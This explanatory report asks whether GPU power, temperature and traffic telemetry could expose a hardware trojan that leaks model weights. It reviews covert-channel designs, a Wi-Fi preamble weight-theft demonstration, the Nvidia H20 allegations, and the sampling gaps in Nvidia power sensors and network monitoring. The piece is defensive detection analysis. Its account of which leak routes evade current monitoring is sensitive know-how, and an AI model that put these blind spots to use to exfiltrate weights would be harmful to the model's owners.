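# Could GPU power, temperature and traffic telemetry reveal a hardware trojan that leaks data?

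## What is a hardware trojan that leaks data, and what traces could it leave?

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. The usual accelerator in a data center is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which does much of the work of training models and of inference, which means running a trained model for users. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. A small model has millions of weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Anyone who copies the weights and knows how the model is structured has the model without having paid to train it. The accelerator must hold the weights in usable form to compute with them, so a tampered chip may be able to access them however careful the surrounding software is.

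A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design, fabrication or packaging. Some trojans corrupt results or shut the chip down. Others exfiltrate data, meaning they send it out of the system without authorisation, and model weights are an obvious target. Data centers collect telemetry, which is measurements that equipment reports automatically, such as a GPU's power draw, its temperature and the number of bytes crossing its links. Whether telemetry could reveal a trojan that leaks data depends first on how the trojan leaks it.

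### How a trojan gets into a chip

Engineers describe a trojan as a payload, which does the harm, and a trigger, which determines when. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that fire at random, triggers that the attacker controls and payloads that run all the time. If a trojan starts leaking after installation, a defender can compare telemetry from before and during the leak, though the leak may be brief. If it has leaked since installation, there is no contrast to detect, because the baseline (the record of normal behavior with which a defender compares new readings) already contains the leak.

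Most companies that design chips no longer own an advanced factory, so they send layout files to a foundry, which makes the chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to those files, at the foundry or along the way, could swap a few of the chip's standard building blocks for others from the same library. No software update can undo the swap. X-ray imaging sharp enough to detect it has so far needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. The more practical method is to grind or etch the chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample.

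Even chips destroyed for inspection may not reveal a trojan. Dorschel and colleagues studied published microscope images of four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation, and found building blocks that look the same from the back but do different things. These lookalikes were more common in the smallest generation, 28 nanometers, which is much coarser than the processes used for current data center GPUs. The team used them to design a working backdoor for a small open-source processor.

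Telemetry is attractive because it covers every installed chip continuously without damaging them, but these advantages don't show that it can detect trojans. Dorschel and colleagues did not test whether power or electromagnetic measurements could detect their trojans, and assumed that doing so would be highly challenging.

### Covert channels and side channels

A trojan that leaks data needs a covert channel, which is a way to send data deliberately through something not meant to carry it, such as power draw or packet timing. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect that reveals information about what a chip is doing. A GPU's power cable can carry both. An ordinary GPU draws more power in some phases of a computation than in others, and a spy with a probe on the cable may be able to infer something about the model from the pattern. That is a side channel, because nobody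 designed the power draw to reveal anything. If a trojan raises the draw to send a 1 and lowers it to send a 0, it is using the power draw as a covert channel.

An attacker exploiting a side channel has to measure the device, which often means having it on a bench, while one who has planted a covert channel only has to receive the signal. Defenders can use side channels too, because a trojan's circuitry, like any other, uses power and gives off heat whatever its designer intended.

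### Three routes out

One way for a trojan to leak data is to encode it in variations of a physical quantity such as power or heat, which engineers call modulation. This could change the power readings and, more slowly, the temperature readings, because a chip and its cooler smooth out rapid changes in heat. Total energy need not change much if power draw falls as often as it rises. Network byte counts stay the same, and so do job running times, unless the trojan varies power by speeding up and slowing down the computation.

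This route works only if someone can sense the variation, and it may well be slow. Abdelazim and colleagues cite rates of 2.5 and 5 bits per second for a trojan that varied the transmit power of a radio chip. At 5 bits per second, a 20-megabyte file takes about a year to send. These rates give only a rough idea of scale for a GPU, because its power supply differs from a radio amplifier.

A trojan could instead copy the data over ordinary links as extra traffic. The byte count on every link the copy crosses must then rise by at least the compressed size of the stolen data. Flow records, which summarize the endpoints, times, and packet and byte counts of each network conversation, may also show a new destination or more traffic in a familiar conversation. If the links are busy, the added packets may delay others. Reading memory and driving a link uses some energy, but probably little compared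 with what a GPU uses for arithmetic, and temperature would hardly change. The defender's one real advantage on this route is that an accelerator's data normally passes through a server, a network card and several switches before it becomes egress (traffic that leaves the data center or a protected part of it), and much of that equipment keeps its own counts.

The remaining route is to alter traffic that the system is already sending. The trojan changes content that nobody checks closely, the gaps between packets, or the fine shape of the electrical or radio signal. It adds no packets, so byte counts, packet counts and endpoints stay the same. Energy use and temperature barely change. Timing changes only if the trojan uses it to carry the data.

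Abdelazim and colleagues list about a dozen such designs for wireless chips. Some hide data in the error-correction bits, and others hide it in small signal imperfections that look like the effects of a cheap transmitter or noisy surroundings. One hides data in the timing of successive packets, and it evaded the statistical tests researchers had devised to detect timing channels.

A trojan that leaks data by altering traffic works only if the alteration survives until it reaches the receiver. A network switch takes in each frame (one unit of transmission on a link) and transmits it afresh, which preserves the contents but not quirks in the electrical signal. A channel that depends on those quirks therefore can't reach a receiver beyond the first switch.

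### The closest demonstration

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) belongs to this last family and comes closest to a hardware test of weight theft by trojan. It used two programmable radio boards, one as the victim's device and one as the eavesdropper. Every Wi-Fi frame opens with a preamble, a fixed pattern that lets the receiver detect the frame and synchronise with it. An ordinary receiver then discards the preamble. The trojan slightly changed this pattern to carry one byte of the weights per frame, and it ran permanently, restarting whenever it reached the end of the model.

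The trojan leaks one byte per Wi-Fi frame. Sending a full-length frame takes about 322 microseconds, including the compulsory pauses before and after it and the acknowledgement, so the leak rate is about 3,105 bytes a second. A model with N weights of p bits each needs N × p / 8 frames. The largest model in the study, a 21.9-megabyte image classifier called MobileNetV3-Large, therefore needs about 21.9 million frames, which take just under two hours on a clean connection. On a weaker connection, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, which was enough to ruin most of the stolen models. Sending the data nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit repaired all of them, but took nine times as long.

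The traces were slight. The infected design used 36,104 logic units, 1% more than the clean one's 35,751. Barbaza and colleagues saw no appreciable extra power consumption, and at the setting they chose, the legitimate receiver made no more errors than with a clean transmitter. The trojan also added no frames. A log of energy, temperature, byte counts and frame times would presumably have looked the same with or without the trojan. However, "no appreciable" extra power could still mean a small increase, and the team gave no figure in watts, so a defender can't tell from this result how sensitive a meter would have to be.

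This experiment differs from a data center in several ways. The models were small, the kind that run on edge devices such as phones and cameras. The prototype also left out the accelerator, because the reprogrammable chip on the board had no room for it, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. Barbaza and colleagues argue that the results still generalize, since the trojan only needs to read memory. That is reasonable for the channel but less so for the footprint, because the 1% figure and the lack of extra power draw are for a modified radio. Nobody measured the footprint of tapping a working accelerator's memory.

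The receiver also had to be within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 meters indoors, and data center GPUs have no Wi-Fi transmitter. At 3,105 bytes per second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take about 17 months to leak. But the rate depends on the number of frames, and data center links carry far more frames per second than Wi-Fi does, so a trojan on those links could leak data faster. The demonstration still shows that a trojan can move a whole model out of a device without sending any extra packets.

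### Real cases and allegations

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan in any data center accelerator. Researchers have built accelerator trojans in the laboratory, but the recent ones don't leak data. The trojan in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) overwrites intermediate values of the computation in a prototype language-model accelerator. Between 50,000 and 100,000 random test inputs never triggered it. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* (2026) lowers the accuracy of a small inference accelerator while speed stays close to normal. Both are evidence that accelerators can host trojans that ordinary testing misses, but they provide little information about what a leak would look like from outside.

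Two stories from outside AI are often retold in papers on hardware trojans, and *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) includes both. The first is that in 2012 researchers found that an attacker could extract secret keys through an undocumented backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military uses. The backdoor was real, but the lack of documentation does not show that somebody planted it to do harm. The second is that a remote "kill switch" in a commercial processor disabled Syrian radar before an Israeli air raid in 2007. The paper presents this as fact, but it is better treated as an allegation.

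The best-known accusation against an AI chip concerns Nvidia's H20, a less advanced data center GPU that the company sells in China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and, according to Fortune (2025), demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". The regulator was concerned about location tracking and remote shutdown. In Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), it cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that the technology was mature. The article doesn't mention a circuit, a measurement or the theft of model weights.

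Nvidia denied the charge the same day (Reuters, *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns*, 2025). It then published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it also argued that optional software under the user's control is not a backdoor. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster then called the chip unsafe (The Standard, *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*). By mid-August, Chinese authorities were discouraging firms from using it, above all for government work (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). No technical evidence for the accusation has become public since. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle much either, partly because the company might not know about a trojan inserted at a foundry.

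Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), and the US Congress is considering a bill that would require location checks for advanced chips. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that Nvidia will make the previously optional tool mandatory for companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It is not a trojan, because its reporting is disclosed.

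### Signal, noise and false alarms

To find a leaking chip in a data center, operators would have to notice its effect on readings that vary all the time. The signal is the change the trojan causes in a reading, and the noise is variation from any other source, such as a different batch of work, warmer cooling water or an imprecise sensor. A detector raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold. It can fail by missing a real leak (a missed detection) or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). The false alarm rate is how often the second error happens. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

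A hypothetical GPU draws 600 watts on average, and its readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 watts. If a trojan adds 1 watt, a detector with its threshold at 630 watts, three standard deviations above the clean chip's average, is nearly useless, because it sets off the alarm in about 1.9 of every 1,000 readings from the infected chip and about 1.3 of every 1,000 from a clean one.

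Averaging makes a small increase in power easier to detect. The scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, so if single readings scatter by 10 watts, the average of 10,000 scatters by only 0.1 watts, and an extra watt stands out by ten standard deviations. However, the readings may not be independent, and the true average may change. If the workload's power draw drifts by 2 watts over the same period, more readings will not help. Detection also depends on how often the equipment takes readings and whether a compromised chip falsifies them.

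With 10,000 GPUs each checked once an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per 1,000 checks means over 300 false alarms a day. To cut that to about one a day, the operator has to set the threshold near 4.5 standard deviations. A leak must then shift the reading by that much to be caught half the time.

Nobody has a collection of real accelerator trojans to learn from, so a natural choice is a one-class detector, which is trained only on normal behavior and flags whatever departs from it. But the training examples must really be normal. Barbaza and colleagues raise this objection to fingerprinting chips by their power and heat, because the method requires a chip that the defender already trusts. If every GPU in a batch carries the same trojan, comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

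Detection also depends on what the detector measures. Abdelazim and colleagues report that earlier one-class detectors, which used a radio's transmitted power, caught trojans that distorted that power systematically but failed on subtler ones, including the preamble channel that Barbaza and colleagues later used. A neural network that examined the raw radio samples did much better. Its compact version was more than 97% accurate across four kinds of trojan on connections of practical quality. But it was trained on examples of the same four kinds, all recorded from a single board over a cable rather than over the air. The 97% accuracy also doesn't imply a 3% false alarm rate, because infected frames make up four-fifths of the dataset. A detector that flagged every frame would score 80% on that dataset, but in a data center with no trojan all of its alarms would be false.

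## What do data centers record about power, temperature and traffic, and how often?

Data centers collect telemetry at many points, from sensors on the GPU's circuit board to the building's electricity meter. At each point, the device refreshes its reading, monitoring software collects it, and the operator stores it, each at its own rate. The slowest of these rates, usually storage, limits what a defender can find afterwards.

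Some readings are gauges, which give the value at that moment, such as power or temperature. Others are counters, which give a total that only goes up, such as bytes sent. The difference between two readings of a counter is the amount added in that time.

### On the GPU

Nvidia has two main interfaces for reading its GPUs. NVML (NVIDIA Management Library), which the command-line tool nvidia-smi uses, reads the GPUs on one machine, and DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) reads them across a fleet. Nvidia's *Field Identifiers* lists what DCGM can report, including board power in watts, energy in millijoules used since the driver last loaded, and GPU and memory temperatures in degrees Celsius.

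The list also includes traffic over PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server, and NVLink, a faster link that connects GPUs to each other, often through switch chips called NVSwitches. DCGM reports the bytes sent and received on both, including packet headers. NVSwitches keep their own throughput counters, so a defender can compare the GPU's count with the switch's, though Nvidia makes both chips.

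Operators don't necessarily collect everything on the list. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, documents the institute's own GPU dashboard, which displays power, energy, both temperatures and PCIe traffic, but not NVLink traffic.

### A power sensor that works part-time

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. Current reaches the GPU chip through a small resistor on the circuit board, and a monitoring chip works out the current from the voltage across that resistor. Nvidia's documentation had little detail on when this sensor measures and for how long, so the researchers wrote a program that switched a GPU between heavy arithmetic and idling in a square wave. On the GPUs they had in hand, they also put an external meter between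 the power supply and the card and logged it 5,000 times a second.

The researchers read the sensor in rapid succession and timed how long each value stayed the same. The value changed about every 100 milliseconds (ms) on the A100 and H100, and every 20 ms on the older V100.

Next they measured how much of those 100 ms each value covered. They set the square wave's period to 100 ms as well. A sensor that averages over the whole period should then give a flat reading halfway between high and low, as the RTX 3090, a gaming card, did. The A100's reading swung up and down, so its averaging window had to be shorter. To find the window's length, the team simulated a sensor and adjusted its window until the simulated readings matched the real ones. The best fit was 25 ms.

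The A100 and H100 measure their power for 25 ms of every 100 ms. During the other 75 ms, the GPU can draw much more or much less power without changing the instantaneous reading. In one demonstration, an A100 ran the same short program several times, and nvidia-smi reported values from 80 to 200 watts.

The readings also had a steady error of roughly 5% in either direction, whereas Nvidia's documentation gives it as 5 watts. At 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. The error probably comes from the resistors, whose values vary slightly from card to card. On any one card, the relation between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear, so a small rise still appears when a defender compares a GPU with its own past readings. Comparing two GPUs is harder, because their readings can differ by tens of watts even when nothing is wrong.

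Errors in energy were larger. Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary workloads, including image recognition and language models, and found that energy calculated from uncorrected nvidia-smi readings was off by 39% on average. When they repeated each workload, shifted its timing between repetitions and corrected for the sensor's delay, the error fell to about 5%. The missing 75 ms doesn't explain all of this improvement, although people sometimes cite it as the cause. Two of the three sensor settings behind the average were on the RTX 3090, which measures continuously or nearly so, and much of the error there came from the delay. That delay matters for short programs but hardly at all for a job that runs for days.

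The missing time should also matter less over long periods. If the workload isn't synchronized with the sensor, the 25 ms windows sample different parts of it, so a long average is about right. The sensor can still miss a brief event that falls between windows.

### What newer drivers and GPUs have changed

Since 2023, Nvidia's drivers have offered two power readings, one averaged over a second and one that Nvidia describes as instantaneous. According to Nvidia's *Field Value Enums*, the averaged reading is available on the Ampere generation and later, except on the chip in the A100. The H100 reports the averaged reading by default, and its "instantaneous" reading is an average over 25 ms.

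The one-second average may not cover the whole second either. Yang and colleagues describe it as a running average of the instantaneous reading. If they are right, it averages ten 25 ms pieces, which cover only 250 ms of each second.

The refresh rate has hardly improved. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, reports about 10 instantaneous readings per second from Nvidia GPUs, and *Kareus* (2026), on saving energy in model training, still uses an interval of about 100 ms. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the GPU's measurement window had shrunk to 20 ms and that the "instantaneous" figure included the processor's power. NVML now lets software request power for the GPU alone or the whole module. Yang and colleagues didn't test Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, so their results don't show what fraction of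 the time those GPUs measure power.

The cumulative energy counter could avoid the problem, but sources disagree about it. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the energy cost of training, describes it as a hardware total that is exact for its purpose. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), which uses the same counter to tune GPU programs, assumes that the sensor's 25% coverage affects it too. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, not the counter, so their results don't settle the question. Running their square wave with an external meter attached and comparing the meter's total with the counter's could settle it. Until then, it is safer to rely on the counter only over long periods, because its accuracy over short ones is unproven.

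Measurements of traffic and utilization have improved more. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered a set of measurements called GPM. Software takes a snapshot at the start and end of an interval, and NVML calculates the average between them. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hardware counts continuously, so the average includes every spike. However, the snapshots must be at least 100 ms apart, and software can't read the raw counts. GPM covers PCIe and NVLink traffic in both directions but not power.

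### From the server to the building

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that monitors the hardware and works even when the main processor is off. It collects temperatures, fan speeds, voltages and the power delivered by each power supply. The power supply readings don't come from the GPU. If the BMC only relays a figure from the GPU, that figure isn't an independent check.

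*Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) describes one of the most thorough published set-ups. The team monitored a research data center in Trieste with about 70 servers for 28 days, reading the GPUs, BMCs and network interfaces every second. They note that BMC power readings typically differ from an external meter's by about 5%, depending on the manufacturer.

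Data centers also measure power outside the server, with rack power distribution units (essentially large power strips with a meter on each socket) and with meters on the building's supply lines. In Trieste, both were read every 30 seconds because their interfaces responded too slowly for more frequent readings to be reliable.

A compromised GPU is less able to influence power meters further away from it, but those meters also measure more unrelated equipment. When Pasianotto and colleagues added up the energy used to run language models for users, the total was 2.4 to 4.6 times the GPU readings alone. The rest went to fans, processors, storage, idle GPUs and cooling. A meter on a rack socket that feeds a whole server also can't show which GPU caused a change in power.

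### Port counters, flow records and sampled packets

Every network card and switch port counts the bytes and packets that pass through it. Monitoring software reads these counters at intervals and subtracts each reading from the next to get the traffic in between. GPUs in different servers often exchange data by remote direct memory access, which bypasses the operating system, so the operating system's own traffic count can miss bytes that the card's hardware counter includes. The Trieste team recorded both ordinary interface counters and those of InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters.

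Operators have traditionally polled switch port counters every one to five minutes, and newer switches can send them every few seconds. Even thorough records may leave these counters out. The Trieste team couldn't run its collection software on the switches, so the published data covers the switches' power consumption but not their port traffic.

Port counters give only totals, so operators use flow records to see where data went. A router or switch treats packets with the same source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol as one flow. For each flow, it records the start time, the time of the latest packet, and the packet and byte counts. It sends this record to a collector when the flow ends or when no packets have arrived for a while, often 15 seconds. It also reports long flows in installments, typically every one to thirty minutes. NetFlow, which Cisco developed, and its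 standardized successor IPFIX work this way.

A flow record contains no packet contents, and its only timing information is when the conversation started and ended. Two conversations that each send a gigabyte over the same minute therefore produce the same record, even if one sends nearly all of it in the first second and the other sends it evenly. Flow records cover only internet protocol traffic that crosses equipment configured to make them, so they omit NVLink transfers and native InfiniBand traffic.

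Looking up every packet on a fast link takes a lot of processing, so many devices examine only a sample. In sFlow, the usual sampling system, the switch picks one packet in N at random and sends a copy of its header to a collector, which groups the packets into conversations. The switch also sends its ordinary port counters at regular intervals. NetFlow devices can sample as well. The collector estimates the number of packets in a conversation by multiplying the sampled number by N. With c sampled packets, the typical relative error is about 1/√c. If N is 1,000, a conversation of a million packets yields about 1,000 samples, which gives a typical error of about 3%. A small conversation may yield no samples.

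### What operators keep

A few research groups have recorded GPU telemetry at short intervals. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded utilization and link traffic on 319 A100s at Princeton every 100 ms, the shortest interval that DCGM supports. This used less than 1% of one processor core per server and produced about 1.5 gigabytes per server per day, or 134 gigabytes per day for the cluster. A cluster at MIT with 448 V100s also stored power every 100 ms in 2021, according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), but only for GPUs that were assigned to a job. The records therefore omit GPUs with no work to do, where a defender would most easily notice unexplained activity.

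One-second intervals are more common in large research installations. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses data from a large academic AI cluster that recorded power, activity and communication every second, producing 162 gigabytes in 31 days. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes Summit, an American supercomputer whose BMCs together sent out 460,000 power and temperature readings a second. A year of these readings took up 8.5 terabytes after compression. For analysis, the Summit team condensed the readings into 10-second windows and kept the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each. These statistics help a defender more than an average alone, because rapid power swings raise the standard deviation even when the mean stays the same.

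Routine monitoring often takes readings less frequently. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) used production data from 14 H100s, with DCGM passing readings every 30 seconds to Prometheus, a common monitoring database. Wassermann and colleagues collected readings from 208 H100s once a minute. Pasianotto and colleagues complain that monitoring systems built for dashboards also allow gaps and keep less detail as data ages. A defender investigating a leak from last year may therefore find only coarse averages.

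Reading one quantity every second from 10,000 GPUs produces 864 million numbers a day, which a modern database can handle, so storage is not the main obstacle to one-second readings. But people set up monitoring to find broken or idle hardware, and a reading every 30 seconds is enough for that. None of these operators trains the largest models, and companies that do may well record more data or less. None of the operators describes routinely using an off-chip probe, a sensor outside the GPU that can sample its power supply at megahertz rates.

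The table gives typical figures. Those for switches and flow records are common settings and vary a lot between networks.

| Quantity | Resolution | How often the device refreshes it | How often operators usually store it | What produces the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power | Milliwatts in NVML, but accurate only to about 5% | 100 ms on A100 and H100 | 1 to 30 s, rarely 100 ms | Current sensor on the GPU board |
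| GPU energy | Millijoules | Unclear | 1 s to 1 min | GPU's cumulative counter |
| GPU and memory temperature | Degrees Celsius | Unclear | 1 to 30 s | Sensors in the GPU and its memory |
| PCIe and NVLink traffic | Bytes | Counts continuously; GPM allows a reading every 100 ms | 1 s to 1 min | Counters in the GPU |
| Server power and temperature | Power to about 5%, per power supply | About 1 s | 1 to 10 s | Power supplies and board sensors, through the BMC |
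| Network card traffic | Bytes and packets | Counts continuously | 1 s to 1 min | Network card |
| Switch port traffic | Bytes and packets | Counts continuously | A few seconds to 5 min | Switch |
| Flow records | Bytes and packets per conversation | When a conversation ends or a timer expires | One record per conversation, more for long ones | Router or switch |
| Sampled packets | One packet in N | At each sampled packet | Headers or estimated totals | Switch |
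| Rack power | Watts per socket | Varies by model | 30 s | Rack power unit |
| Building power | Watts per supply line | Varies by model | 30 s | Building meter |

### How fast a change the readings can follow

To track a repeating rise and fall in a GPU's power, a monitor must take more than two readings per cycle. Ten readings a second can therefore track only cycles slower than 5 Hz, and one reading a second can track only those slower than 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, a cycle must last longer than a minute to be tracked.

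If a trojan signalled through a GPU's power draw at 5 bits per second, the same rate as the radio trojan mentioned earlier, alternating bits would make the power vary at 2.5 Hz. Readings every 100 ms could follow that pattern, but one reading per second would be too slow.

Variation that is too fast for the sampling rate can appear in the record as a slower variation, an effect called aliasing. A 9 Hz variation read 10 times a second looks the same as one at 1 Hz, because each reading falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the last. Yang and colleagues saw this when their square wave on the A100 drifted slightly from its intended 100 ms period. The readings rose and fell slowly, although the GPU was switching about ten times a second. A defender who finds a slow rhythm in stored readings therefore can't assume that the GPU was varying that slowly.

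Slow sampling also obscures the order of events more than their size. If power jumps quickly between two levels and each reading captures a brief moment, some readings will be high and others low. They won't show the pattern of the jumps, but they will vary more than they would at constant power.

Averaging removes even the spread. If a sensor averages over a window of W seconds, it includes part of each rise and part of each fall, and these partly cancel. A smooth variation of frequency f shrinks by the factor

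|sin(πfW) / (πfW)|

With a window of 0.1 seconds, a 5 Hz variation completes half a cycle in each window. Then πfW is π/2, the sine is 1, and the factor is 2/π, or about 0.64. If the true power swings by 10 watts either side of its mean, the averaged power swings by at most 6.4 watts. At 10 Hz the window contains one full cycle, so the rises and falls cancel, the factor is zero, and the reading would stay flat even if the GPU's power were swinging by 100 watts.

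The same formula gives these factors for the three windows that matter most on recent Nvidia GPUs:

| Averaging window | 0.5 Hz | 2.5 Hz | 5 Hz | 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 100 ms | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 s | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The 25 ms window preserves fast variation much better than the one-second average that H100s report by default, though it can't prevent aliasing. A 10 Hz variation keeps 90% of its size within each window, but at ten readings a second every window covers the same part of the cycle, so the variation appears as a constant error. The last row assumes that the sensor measures throughout the second. If it instead averages ten 25 ms windows, the 10 Hz variation causes the same constant error.

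Storing readings infrequently also loses information. When a database collects the one-second average every 30 seconds, the other 29 seconds are not recorded. The 25 ms reading, collected at the same interval, covers 1/1,200 of the GPU's running time.

Infrequent sampling loses less information about temperature because temperature changes slowly. In the data behind *The Model Parking Tax*, readings stayed correlated for three to five minutes, so 336,000 of them contained about as much information as 16,000 to 26,000 independent ones. Recording temperature every 100 ms would add very little.

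### What cumulative counters keep and lose

A counter has no such gaps, because it keeps a running total however rarely it is read. If a network card's counter shows 5,000 gigabytes sent at noon and 5,060 a minute later, the card sent 60 gigabytes in that minute, whether steadily or in bursts. An operator who can store only one reading a minute is therefore better off storing the energy counter than the power gauge. Wassermann and colleagues used the energy counter on their H100s and calculated average power from the differences between readings.

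Data can be lost when counters reset. The energy total returns to zero when the driver reloads. Nvidia warns that NVML's PCIe byte counters can wrap, or return to zero after reaching their maximum. A 32-bit byte counter, for example, holds about 4.3 gigabytes, so a link carrying 50 gigabytes a second would fill it in less than a tenth of a second. If a counter wraps several times between readings, subtracting one reading from the next doesn't give the traffic between them.

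The greater limitation is that an energy total doesn't show when the energy was used. If a GPU draws an extra 100 watts for one second, it uses 100 extra joules, which raises the average over a minute by only 1.7 watts. A gauge read during that second would have shown the full 100-watt increase. Rises and falls in power that cancel out within the minute don't change the total.

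## How much do these readings vary in ordinary training and inference?

Ordinary work can change a GPU's power draw by hundreds of watts within a second, which could easily hide a leak that adds a watt or two. But the job itself causes much of this variation, so a defender who knows what the job is doing can predict part of it.

### A training step as the meters record it

Training repeats the same cycle, called a step or iteration, many thousands of times. Each GPU runs its share of a batch of training data through a forward pass, which produces predictions, then a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. The GPUs combine these proposed changes, called gradients, usually through an operation called all-reduce that gives every GPU the same total. An optimizer then updates the weights. Training is usually synchronous, so no GPU starts the next step until all of them have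 finished.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025), includes power readings from a large production job on H100 servers. The team explains that during the forward and backward passes, a GPU draws close to its thermal design power (TDP), the most it can sustain, which is 700 watts for an H100. While the GPUs exchange gradients, their arithmetic units have little to do, and power can fall close to the idle level. The team gives no separate power figure for the optimizer update, which follows the exchange.

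This cycle takes from about one second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the variation in the published readings lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so one reading a second misses the faster part of it. GPUs can also exceed their TDP for about 50 ms, as long as their average power over a full second stays within it.

Some jobs have shallower dips. Many training programs start exchanging some gradients while the GPU is still computing others, which shortens the quiet phase. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) found that this overlap also raises peak power. A software change can therefore alter the power pattern of the same model.

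Checkpoints and unpredictable failures also interrupt the cycle. At regular intervals, the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, so that it can resume after a failure. Power drops while the GPUs wait. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a power failure in one server during the experiments made its GPUs run more than four times slower and disrupted the whole job. Because the other GPUs have to wait for the slowest one, a fault in one server can lower the power readings of thousands of healthy GPUs.

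### From one GPU to a cluster

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of servers with four H100s ten times a second. Idle GPUs drew 72.5 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 watts, so an extra watt should stand out unless the chip reports false readings.

The team then trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 of these servers. The combined power of the GPUs and processors ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The largest swings came when the program paused training to test the model by generating images, so they reflect this benchmark's schedule as well as the training.

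The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, about sixteenfold from one server to 16, because the servers' power draw rose and fell together. If the servers had varied independently, it would have grown only fourfold, the square root of 16. Adding up the readings of many GPUs in one job therefore doesn't average out the swings.

Power readings taken less often show less variation. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports readings taken once a minute through the rack power unit of a server with eight H100s. While the server trained a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the highest reading was only 6% above the median, but one reading a minute is too few to show individual training steps.

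Job settings mattered more. When the team trained ResNet, an image classifier, with 4,096 images per batch instead of 512, the server's median power rose by almost 1.6 kilowatts. A defender comparing readings from different weeks therefore needs to know whether the batch size changed.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that the grid power drawn by 100,000 H100s could swing by 66.7 megawatts, or 667 watts per GPU. This assumes that each GPU's draw moves between 100 and 700 watts, that its power supply is 90% efficient, and that all the GPUs make the full swing at the same moment. Choukse and colleagues put real swings within a single data center at tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

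| Equipment | Work | Power | Period of the swings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Idle; stress test | 72.5 W; 696 W | None | Vercellino and colleagues |
| One GPU in a large job | Training | Near idle to near TDP | About 1 s to tens of seconds | Choukse and colleagues |
| Server with 8 H100s | Idle | 1.86 kW | None | Latif and colleagues |
| Server with 8 H100s | Training ResNet, small or large batches | Median 4.68 or 6.26 kW | Hidden by one-minute readings | Latif and colleagues |
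| Server with 8 H100s | Training Llama 2 | Median 7.92 kW, maximum 8.42 kW | Hidden by one-minute readings | Latif and colleagues |
| 16 servers with 4 H100s each | Training Stable Diffusion | About 12 to 48 kW | Irregular, largest during tests of the model | Vercellino and colleagues |
| 100,000 H100s | Training, calculated | Swing of 66.7 MW | 1 to 10 s, assumed | *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* |

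### What power smoothing does to the readings

Power swings of tens of megawatts can disturb the electricity grid and damage generators, so operators have started to smooth them. Smoothing changes the readings a defender sees, in ways that depend on where the smoothing happens.

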